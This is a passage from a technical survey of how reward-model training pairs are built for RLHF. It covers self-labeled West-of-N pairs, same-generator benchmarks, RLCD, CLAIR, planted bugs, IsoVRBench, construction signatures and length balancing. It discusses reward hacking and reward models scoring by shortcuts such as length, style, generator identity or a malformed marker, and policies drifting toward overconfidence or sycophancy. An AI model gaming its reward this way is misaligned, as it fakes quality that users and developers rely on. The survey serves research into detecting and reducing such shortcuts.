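Pace and colleagues also prove a bound on labeling errors. Suppose the scorer's estimated probability that one response beats another is never off by more than ε. If some pair has a certain winner, the scorer gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the pair it selects has an estimated probability at least that high, so the true probability that the label is correct is at least

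1 − 2ε.

For ε = 0.1 that is 80%. For ε = 0.25 it is 50%, no better than a coin flip.

The bound is weakest for pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses. ε is the worst error over all pairs, and searching for extreme scores tends to find the responses that the scorer misjudges most. With the length-biased scorer from the earlier theoretical example, the highest-scoring response would be about 3.3 standard deviations both better and longer than the lowest-scoring one. The new reward model would learn both differences from labels that look very reliable.

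A second round can pass the mistake on, since the new reward model labels the next set of pairs. When Pace and colleagues ran a second round, the picks kept improving, but the gain in accuracy on human pairs shrank. They saw no sign of reward hacking with up to 64 samples. However, the preference model used to compute win rates had learned from human labels in the same dataset, so it would probably miss a bias that those labelers shared. GPT-4 ratings supported the main result, but they could share that bias too. The method also helped less when the first scorer was weak, as on a dataset of helpful chat responses where it ranked only 66.9% of human pairs correctly.

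Developers have also mixed policy responses into larger training sets. *AceMath* (2024) used its own math policies to answer 30,000 problems and included the resulting pairs in its reward model's training data.

### Benchmarks with one model on both sides

In a benchmark that mixes generators, a reward model can score well by recognizing which generator produced each output. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that, for video, generator identity alone predicts human preferences better than a leading reward model does.

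*RM-Bench* and *JudgeBench*, both from 2024, avoid source cues by having GPT-4o write both responses in a pair. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues sampled several answers to each hard question, kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had rejected only because of their format, since format would otherwise have revealed the label. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, math and programming.

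In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the same approach for math and programming. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers and had people check the results. For harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they used an overcautious version of GPT-4o to write needless refusals. The exception is a set of 284 harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so the source of each response determines its label.

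GPT-4o then rewrote every response in *RM-Bench* as a short summary and as detailed plain text, which makes three versions including the original with markdown formatting. The benchmark compares each correct version with each incorrect one, giving nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

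The best reward model in the first tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, averaging 70.1%. If score differences are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that a more elaborate style raised a response's score about as much as being correct did. So style can badly mislead a reward model even when one generator wrote both responses. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, by contrast, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it preferred plainer answers.

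On *JudgeBench*, the first five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. Four of them got exactly half of the programming pairs right. With 350 pairs, the sampling error for each overall score is about 2.6 points, so the order of the five means little.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The table combines the 2024 results with those in *Skill-RM* (2026), which compares other reward models with a language model given a packaged evaluation procedure.

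| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024 result) | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The two Skywork models based on Llama-3.1-8B are the same size, so better training must explain most of the improvement between them. The newer model averages 92.8 on *RM-Bench*, so it scored at least 78% on the hard comparisons, even if it got every easy and normal one right. It is therefore much less affected by these particular style differences than its predecessor. Some of the improvement may come from prior exposure to the test material, because *RM-Bench* takes its math and programming problems from older public benchmarks.

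High scores on these benchmarks don't guarantee a useful reward. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained their policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the policy's average on the five contests rose only from 35.2 to 36.0. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between *RM-Bench* scores and the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. But they had only four reward models, and even the higher correlation wasn't statistically significant.

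### Missing cue or smaller contrast?

Reward models scored lower on these benchmarks than on earlier ones. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models reached 97% on RewardBench's math and programming pairs, while none they tested scored above 64% overall on *JudgeBench*. Using one generator for both responses removes the source cue, but it also makes the responses closer in quality. *JudgeBench* also keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, and these tend to be hard.

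Tan and colleagues helped separate these causes by making a second version of *JudgeBench* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. Neither version has a generator cue, so the missing cue can't explain Claude's drop of almost 20 points. Claude did worse on questions it tends to get wrong, where the wrong answer in each pair was a mistake it would make itself.

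The language models' accuracy as judges also tracked their accuracy when answering the same questions directly. For three of the four models, the two overall accuracies were within two points of each other. When a judge relies on working out the answer, a familiar style helps it little, but hard questions can greatly reduce its accuracy.

The factual questions that Malik and colleagues wrote for RewardBench 2 were also about equally hard whether the responses came from one model or several. Together, these results suggest that difficult questions and plausible mistakes account for more of the low scores than the missing source cue does. But the results come mostly from factual and reasoning questions, which have right answers. The cue could matter more in open-ended chat, where reward models have less other information to use.

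The safety pairs in *RM-Bench* can't show whether source cues raise a reward model's accuracy. The top reward model scored 95.7% on safety, where most pairs include a response from the uncensored Llama, and 54.5% on programming, where none do. But it is also far easier to tell a refusal from harmful instructions than to tell working code from code with a subtle bug.

### The missing experiment with held-out generators

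No published study appears to have trained matched reward models on same-generator and mixed-generator pairs and tested both on generators absent from the training data, though a few results come close.

Liu and colleagues tested four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. The model trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses come mainly from one generator, scored highest on *RM-Bench* at 60.1%, and the one trained on Chatbot Arena, which has 20 generators, scored lowest at 52.2%. This result may support same-generator data, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelers. HH-RLHF includes many pairs about harmful requests, which should help with the safety part of *RM-Bench*. In the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, HH-RLHF gave the lowest accuracy of four datasets when the test pairs came from UltraFeedback's many generators.

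Curci and colleagues found that drawing on more generators improved the average score of three of four DPO policies, but their baseline used a fixed pair of generators rather than one generator for both responses.

*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns small Python programs that check whether an output is correct, using only GPT-4.1's outputs, and then tests them on outputs from other models. The programs often transferred well, improving F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 54.4 points. In a few cases they gave no gain or made results slightly worse. Reward models need the same kind of test, but similar success can't be assumed, because a neural reward model has more opportunity to pick up a generator's style than a program that checks explicit conditions.

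A suitable experiment for reward models would need at least four generators. Researchers could collect several responses per prompt from generators A and B. They could then train one reward model on A–A and B–B pairs and another on A–B pairs. Both training sets could contain the same responses and differ only in how they are paired. The labeling method and average quality contrast should also match, since both affected results in the DPO experiments.

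The test pairs would come from generators C and D. Pairs from C alone or D alone would measure how well each reward model judges quality within an unfamiliar style. Pairs with one response from each generator would also test whether its scores are comparable across generators, which same-generator training leaves undetermined in the toy model. If C is usually better than D, the pairs where D's response is better should be scored separately, because a reward model that merely favors C's style would get them wrong.

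Such a test would have to be much larger than *JudgeBench*. If the two reward models disagreed on a fifth of the test pairs, the test would need about 1,750 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy.

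## Experiments that make the worse response from the better one's generator

Two ordinary samples from one generator are often close in quality, and someone still has to decide which is better. A developer can avoid both problems by deliberately making one response worse or better. The change determines the label, so no one has to compare the texts. If one generator writes both responses, its identity still can't predict the label. West-of-N, by contrast, only selects from ordinary samples.

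The change that makes a response worse can leave a trace of its own, called a construction signature. If every rejected response has gone through a step that no preferred response has, this trace can predict the label as well as a second generator's style would.

### Contrasting prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) samples both responses from one base model but changes a few words of the prompt. If the question is how long the train journey from 9:40 to 13:05 takes, the positive prompt might ask for a helpful answer and the negative prompt for an unhelpful one. The model might write "3 hours 25 minutes" for the first and "That depends on the train" for the second. RLCD always marks the response to the positive prompt as preferred, trains a reward model on many such pairs and uses that reward model to train the policy.

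The method has two rules for writing the prompts. The positive one should bring out the desired quality more often, and the wording of the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. The second rule matters because the result of Pukdee and colleagues for source-fixed labels applies to two prompts as well as to two generators. The fitted reward is

r(x,y) = log( p(y | positive prompt) / p(y | negative prompt) ),

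up to a constant for each question. Whatever the negative prompt makes more common loses points, even if it does no harm. If a request for an unhelpful answer also makes the model curt, the reward model learns to penalize short answers.

In the main baseline, the generator sampled two responses to the same neutral prompt and then judged them. RLCD and this baseline both draw each pair from one generator, so comparing them tests how the pairs are constructed rather than the effect of removing source cues. When LLaMA-7B generated the data, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD policy's output to the baseline's in 71 to 85% of comparisons, depending on the task. With LLaMA-30B the range was 36 to 60%, although human raters judged RLCD equal to the baseline or slightly better.

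Yang and colleagues then kept RLCD's texts but had the generator relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76 to 89% of comparisons when the generator had 7B parameters, but in only 36 to 55% when it had 30B. The 7B model could write a bad answer when asked but couldn't reliably recognize one. A stronger labeler removes most of RLCD's advantage, and today's labelers are much stronger than LLaMA-30B.

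A model also doesn't always follow its prompt, so the "better" response is sometimes worse. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) extends RLCD with a score for each response and trains the policy with DPO. The score is based on how much more probable the positive prompt makes the response than the negative prompt does. It identifies responses that ignored their prompt, but it is essentially the ratio above, so it rewards the same irrelevant differences.

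### A good answer to a different instruction

In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a model first answers the user's instruction normally. It then writes a related but different instruction and a good answer to it, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. For the train question, the altered instruction might change the arrival time to 14:05. The rejected response would then be "4 hours 25 minutes", which is as fluent and confident as the right answer.

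They used these pairs to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that reasons in writing before choosing a response. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct wrote both responses for each of 20,582 reasoning instructions from real users. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgments from the judge and trained on one that agreed with the label. They discarded a pair only if all 15 disagreed, so a wrong label could stay in the training data if even one judgment agreed with it. They trained the judge in five rounds, using the latest version to write the reasoning for each new round.

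The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. In the GSM8K row, the pairs are ordinary right and wrong answers to grade-school math problems, sampled from one model.

| Training pairs | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| Altered instructions, one run | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| GSM8K answers, one run | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 79.3 |
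| Altered instructions, five rounds | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| Human-labeled HelpSteer2 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 | 85.6 |

The overall score after five rounds was higher than with human-labeled pairs, but the largest gain was in Chat Hard. Many of the pairs there come from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark whose worse responses often answer a similar but different instruction, and the judge was trained on pairs made in nearly the same way. Scores rose less on ordinary responses that people had compared, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2.

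The GSM8K pairs improved Reasoning more than the altered instructions did in one run, but did not improve Chat Hard. This pattern suggests that a judge mainly learns to catch the kind of error in its training pairs, though the two datasets also differ in subject.

Later work has partly returned to ordinary samples. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) sampled two answers to each of 80,000 prompts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4o to label the better one. This requires a labeling step, but the mistakes in the data are ones the generator makes on its own.

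### A minimal revision

CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) creates a pair by improving a response instead of worsening it. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each prompt, then asked the stronger GPT-4-turbo to improve the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. If Llama writes "The journey takes 4 hours 25 minutes", the revision changes only the 4 to a 3.

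The two responses in a pair like this can differ only slightly in layout or tone. Such pairs also suit DPO, because every token before the first change contributes equally to both sides of the loss and cancels out.

The best policy trained on 32,000 CLAIR pairs scored 7.65 points above the original Llama model on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. CLAIR pairs also produced better results than the other datasets in the paper, but the best result was only partly due to the data because it also relied on a new training objective.

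CLAIR pairs aren't strictly same-generator, because GPT-4-turbo writes the changed words. Those words are always in the preferred response, so GPT-4-turbo's vocabulary could become a small but very consistent cue.

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) used a similar method for programming, although its revisions could also extend the code. Llama-3-8B drafted solutions. Llama-3-70B revised 82% of them and judged the rest good enough, which gave about 41,600 pairs. The pipeline removed comments from the code because model-written comments can make faulty code "sound right".

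### Planted bugs

Code-Preference-Pairs starts from a program, has a model introduce a bug, and pairs the broken version with the corrected one. For example, the model might change a loop so that it skips the last item in a list. The model may also leave a comment pointing out the error, and a reward model could learn to detect the comment instead of the bug. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dataset removes such comments so that style can't reveal the label.

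Its separate effect is hard to judge because researchers have trained reward models on it as part of larger mixtures. *RM-R1* (2025) took 8,000 pairs from it. Chen and colleagues combined it with three other datasets, and their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 63.2% on the programming part of RM-Bench, its lowest score among the benchmark's four domains. GPT-4o made the programming errors in RM-Bench naturally, so training on planted bugs evidently didn't make natural ones easy to spot.

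*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) creates bugs without a language model. A program changes one place in a correct solution, for instance by swapping a comparison or shifting a range by one, and keeps the changed version only if it fails a hidden test that the original passes. This produced 7,358 buggy programs for 726 basic Python problems. The paper trains models to judge single programs, but each buggy version and its original would also make a preference pair with a verified label and no comment revealing the bug.

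### One change at a time in IsoVRBench

*IsoVRBench* concerns video, but it offers the clearest controlled comparison between constructed pairs and human preferences. In each pair, the preferred video is the anchor, and an intervention changes a chosen property of it to produce the worse video. Five of the eight interventions keep the anchor's generator, and the last three in the table switch to a weaker one.

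| Intervention | What is different in the worse video | People who agreed with the label | Best of nine existing reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments in the wrong order | 100% | 60.8% |
| Frame Hold | Repeated frames, so motion stutters | 93% | 71.6% |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between fixed frames | 100% | 84.7% |
| Attribute Edit | One detail that contradicts or is missing from the prompt | 98% | 78.9% |
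| Reduced Steps | 8 refinement steps in place of 50 | 84% | 80.5% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | A weaker generator continues the first frame | 98% | 76.3% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | A 5-billion-parameter generator | 98% | 89.6% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | A 1.3-billion-parameter generator | 100% | 81.6% |

The human figures come from 45 pairs per intervention. Viewers noticed every shuffled video, but no existing reward model scored much above chance on these videos at its standard settings. Training on human preferences between separately generated videos had apparently made these models little better at judging the order of events. Constructed pairs can isolate a difference like this, which natural pairs rarely do.

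The researchers also checked whether an intervention changed only its target. In Motion Re-gen, people thought the anchor looked better in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference, which suggested a loss of image quality. But when they saw single frames instead, they judged 41 of 45 pairs equal and split three to one on the other four, so the change in motion had influenced their earlier opinion of the images.

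The researchers made 160,000 training pairs, 20,000 per intervention. They trained one reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on these pairs alone. A second, IsoVRM-VR, started from VideoReward, which had already been trained on human preferences. VideoReward is also the comparison because it has the same base model and architecture as IsoVRM-Q2 but was trained on a larger, human-labeled dataset. The table gives accuracy on human preferences.

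| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

IsoVRM-Q2 beat its human-data counterpart by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0 but scored lower on the other three benchmarks. That is still a strong result for a reward model trained without human preference labels. The MJ-Bench-Video comparison is very imprecise because it covers only 116 pairs.

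### Inherited generator rankings

Two of VBench-2.0's four generators are absent from VideoReward's training data. This difference from the other benchmarks may explain the result. The next table compares how often each generator wins according to people and two reward models.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | People | VideoReward | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
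| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% | 70.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% | 9.7% |

VideoReward overrates both familiar generators and underrates both unfamiliar ones. The clearest case is CogVideo, which won 44.8% of its comparisons in the training data. VideoReward still gives it a 40.9% win rate on a benchmark where people give it 28.1%. But with only four generators, a pattern this consistent would arise by chance one time in eight.

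Such a shortcut also works on the benchmarks themselves. The researchers built a predictor that takes no video as input and picks whichever of the two generators won more often against the other in the rest of the data. It matched 77.4% of human preferences on VideoGen-RewardBench, 74.1% on GenAI-Bench and 78.2% on VBench-2.0, more than VideoReward did on any of them. Some of this accuracy reflects real quality, since better generators do make better videos, but a reward model can score well on these benchmarks without examining the videos closely.

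IsoVRM-VR no longer favors the familiar generators, but it exaggerates the gap between the best and the worst, partly because a fixed score gives the same result every time while people's judgments vary. Three of its interventions also train it to prefer the stronger generator's video. Generator identity predicts so many of the labels in VBench-2.0 that separating generators more sharply raises accuracy there. Some of the gain may therefore come from a more accurate preference among generators rather than from less reliance on the source.

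An ablation partly addresses this concern. Leaving out the three cross-generator interventions lowered IsoVRM-Q2's accuracy by 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, 1.6 on GenAI-Bench and 0.5 on MJ-Bench-Video. Trained on same-generator pairs alone, the model therefore kept more than 90% of its margin over chance. *IsoVRBench* gives no such figure for VBench-2.0, the one benchmark where IsoVRM-Q2 beat VideoReward, so the cross-generator pairs could still explain that win.

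### A reward model that detects the construction

After training, both new reward models scored at least 99% on unseen prompts for six of the eight interventions, including Reduced Steps, where people agreed with the label only 84% of the time. The reward models must have picked up traces of how the worse responses were made that viewers overlooked or didn't mind. Critics of constructed pairs would expect this. A reward model can get nearly every training pair right by detecting such traces, which doesn't help once the policy produces ordinary responses.

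The effect on video generation suggests that the reward models learned more than how to spot artificial defects. The researchers trained the same video generator against each reward model and had people compare the results for 80 prompts. The version trained with IsoVRM-Q2 beat the VideoReward version in 56% of 240 judgments. If IsoVRM-Q2 had learned only to spot those defects, the generator shouldn't have improved in ways people could see. But the margin is small, and repeated judgments of the same comparison often differed.

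Text datasets can contain much cruder signatures. *RM-R1* describes one in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public training set. In one source, which supplies about 30% of the data, the rejected responses consistently contained a malformed start-of-turn marker that the preferred ones lacked. The rejected responses also tended to run over several turns. Most of these pairs concern math and code, so a reward model could have appeared to learn both subjects by detecting the marker. *RM-R1* dropped the source, as did *Reason Only When Needed* (2026).

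### How to test for a signature

Some signatures are too subtle to notice by reading. One way to find them is to test how well a classifier can predict the label without access to the content. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalized RewardBench* for a benchmark of 2,830 constructed pairs. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses to each question, using a list of points that mattered to the particular user for the preferred response and instructions to avoid those points for the rejected one.

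They trained two simple classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used length, average sentence length, vocabulary variety, punctuation and number of sentences. Accuracy on held-out data ranged from 61% to 65%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably reveal the label, but most of the reward models they tested scored between 60% and 75%, where chance is 50%. Style may also be more revealing in pairs than the classifiers' accuracy suggests. If they judged one response at a time and their scores were roughly normally distributed, the same information could be used to pick the preferred response out of a pair 66 to 71% of the time. The tested reward models hadn't trained on this benchmark and may not have used these cues, but a reward model that did train on such pairs could easily learn them.

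A second test measured shared wording with ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 for no words in common to 1. The two responses in a pair overlapped by about 0.4 on average, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that their styles were close. But a single recurring phrase on one side could reveal the label without much effect on overlap, so the test is weak evidence about signatures. The researchers also found that preferred responses overlapped with the list of the user's points 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones did. Responses that cover those points would naturally share words with them, but Gemini could also have copied phrases from its prompt.

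In the third test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every response, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. If exact wording had revealed the label, accuracy should have fallen. However, the paraphrases may have preserved other cues, such as length and the order of points, and Ma and colleagues don't report the style classifiers' accuracy on the new text. The accuracies they give for the original responses also differ from their main results by up to 6.5 points, which is more than the effect they were testing for.

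Because the developer knows what is wrong with the rejected response in a constructed pair, they can also check whether a judge that explains its choices names the defect. *R-Align* (2026) uses the term spurious correctness for a right choice with a wrong reason, such as citing style when the real difference is a calculation error. Chen and colleagues measured spurious correctness while training a judge on a mixture of constructed and ordinary pairs. Rewarding only the right choice raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but spurious correctness rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, spurious correctness fell to 5.1%.

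A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but code allows a stricter test. *Honesty Is a Race* requires a model that claims a program has a bug to supply an input on which the program fails. Recognizing the source's signature doesn't help the model find such an input. Before any training on the task, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B flagged 62% of held-out buggy programs, and 61% of the inputs it proposed were valid.

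### Planted errors and natural ones

Even without a signature, a reward model can learn the wrong errors. Suppose a generator normally gets the train question right 80% of the time, says "4 hours 25 minutes" 18% of the time and gives an absurd answer such as "22 hours" 2% of the time. Asked for a deliberate mistake, it gives the absurd answer 82% of the time, "4 hours 25 minutes" 3% of the time and, by accident, the right answer 15% of the time. The fitted reward from RLCD then gives these scores:

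| Answer | Normal prompt | Prompt for a mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 25 minutes | 80% | 15% | 1.67 |
| 4 hours 25 minutes | 18% | 3% | 1.79 |
| 22 hours | 2% | 82% | −3.71 |

This reward model would rank about 90% of the constructed pairs correctly, counting ties as half. But it scores the generator's typical mistake above the right answer, because the mistake is even stronger evidence that a response came from the normal prompt. If the developer removes every pair whose rejected answer is correct, the right answer ranks highest. Checking the labels therefore matters even when the construction is supposed to guarantee them.

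RLCD's results suggest a similar mismatch. Its reward models trained on contrasting harmlessness prompts agreed with people on only 52.4% of human-labeled pairs with the 7B generator and 55.9% with the 30B one. Agreement on helpfulness was higher, at 64.4% and 66.7%. Weak generators may explain part of this, and training on judged pairs of the same model's ordinary samples worked no better. But the human-labeled responses were not prompted to be harmful, so their faults were probably less blatant than those in the training pairs. Malik and colleagues also found with RewardBench 2 that reward models detect errors more easily when a generator was asked to make them.

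Code offers some contrary evidence. *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Bug Repair* (2021) cites earlier studies which found that small automatic changes to programs were representative of real bugs. But human programmers wrote those bugs. A language model's typical error may be a misreading of the specification that affects the whole program, and a change in one place can't imitate that.

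Developers can measure the gap by sampling ordinary responses from the policy, checking which are correct, and testing the reward model on them. *IsoVRBench* requires its altered videos to look like plausible generator output, but it tests only whether people notice the change and whether the change is limited to its target.

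## Experiments with length matching and rewriting

Length matching and rewriting start from existing pairs and try to remove differences unrelated to quality, whereas constructed pairs get their contrast from a deliberate change to one response.

### Four ways to match length

In the train example, A's correct answer is four words long, while B's wrong answer has a heading, three bullets and an offer of help. A developer has four main options for removing the length cue.

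| Method | What happens to the train pair | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Discard unequal pairs | The pair drops out | The remaining prompts are those where both generators write about the same amount |
| Truncate | B's answer stops partway | B may lose its conclusion, and the abrupt ending marks the side that was longer |
| Regenerate to a target | Both generators answer again in about 40 words | A pads, B omits, and the old label may no longer apply |
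| Balance which side is longer | The pair stays, and pairs with a longer winner drop out until the two kinds are equally common | Lengths still differ within pairs, and the loss falls on one kind of pair |

Discarding pairs is the simplest method, but it can remove much of the data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tried it on formatting instead of length. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and deleted the 57% that contained bold text or a list. The table shows the resulting reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and how often it preferred a formatted response to the same response without the formatting.

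| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed both preferences but lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The method in the last row kept all the data and split the reward into two parts, one that captures the formatting signal and one that a penalty keeps uncorrelated with that signal. The resulting reward model was about as neutral as with deletion and lost almost no accuracy, so deletion's accuracy loss came from discarding pairs rather than from removing the cue.

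A filter also has to catch nearly every biased pair. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favored bold text, amounting to 0.7% of the filtered dataset, the preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88.0%.

Regenerating responses to a target length keeps the prompts but can change the content. For example, the short versions in *RM-Bench* contain only the key information and omit detail a reader might have valued.

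### Length-balanced data in 2023

The best-known test of balancing, in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), used LLaMA-7B and three datasets. Always choosing the longer response matched the label on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers, labeled by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD.

Length dominated what the policies learned, even though these skews look mild. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gained through PPO remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. Simulated annotators preferred those policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, almost the same as the 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with real reward models. The simulated annotators may have favored longer responses.

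To balance the data, they grouped pairs by length difference in steps of ten tokens and removed the surplus, so that a preferred response was, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. Given the skews above, this must have removed at least 11%, 19% and 26% of the three datasets. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

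| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary data | Accuracy, balanced data | Length correlation, ordinary data | Length correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by eight to nine points. If the test pairs still skewed toward long winners, some of that drop came from losing a cue that helped on the test. On WebGPT, though, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, so there seems to have been little to learn besides length.

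The correlation with length persisted on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models rely on a small set of easy, length-biased examples, because the models' confident predictions followed length whether they were right or wrong. The correlation on RLCD may also have a more benign cause. Its rejected responses come from a prompt for unhelpful answers, so a reward model that has learned to detect helpfulness may score longer answers higher because they contain more help.

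The effect on policies was also uneven. With the balanced Stack reward model, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and the simulated annotators preferred them in 57% of comparisons. With the balanced RLCD reward model, the policy won only 44% of comparisons.

Another method added pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled better than a preferred response to some other prompt. The length correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. These pairs presumably train the reward model to score responses on whether they address the prompt, which can't be determined from length.

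### What a length penalty displaced

Later work has mostly corrected the reward instead of the data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to fit the relationship between length and reward, which earlier methods assumed was linear or left unspecified. It reports better results with best-of-N sampling and DPO. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularizer to the reward model's training and finds this works better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

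Removing one cue can push a policy toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a strong Skywork reward model, using the reward

r(x,y) − λ · (tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. But the confidence that the policy expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

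Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, since hedges take up tokens. Shorter responses also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy even if the penalty didn't favor confidence. The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, it subtracts eight points per 100 tokens, so if the reward model's scores keep their Bradley-Terry meaning, a response 100 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one would almost certainly lose. A milder penalty might do less harm.

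A correction can also appear to work on pooled data but fail within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length in the pooled data fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their length preference before the correction.

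They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it or gone too far, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the same correction to the same reward model has different outcomes depending only on the policy at the start of training. They propose measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in the trained policy's own output. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reports enough to show that its correction removed a bias without moving it.

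Length matching changes the training pairs instead of adding a penalty, and nobody appears to have tested whether it has the same effect. The mechanism could apply, because a reward model that can't use length is more likely to rely on other features that predict the label. In *More is Less*, matching average lengths did little to reduce the harm from source-fixed pairs.

### A protocol for rewriting both responses

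A style-normalizing rewrite tries to remove many cues at once. A careful version has five steps.

1. Choose a neutral style that isn't the house style of either generator. Otherwise one side passes through almost unchanged, and the amount of rewriting becomes a cue.
2. Rewrite each response separately, with the same outside model and the same prompt. The rewriter shouldn't see the other response or any label.
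3. Check that each rewrite makes the same claims as its original, including the wrong ones. If either fails, redo or drop the whole pair.
4. Show the two rewrites in random order. The five AI judges in *Judging the Judges* had almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale where their style bias reached 0.76, but randomizing costs nothing.
5. Label the rewrites, without showing the originals.

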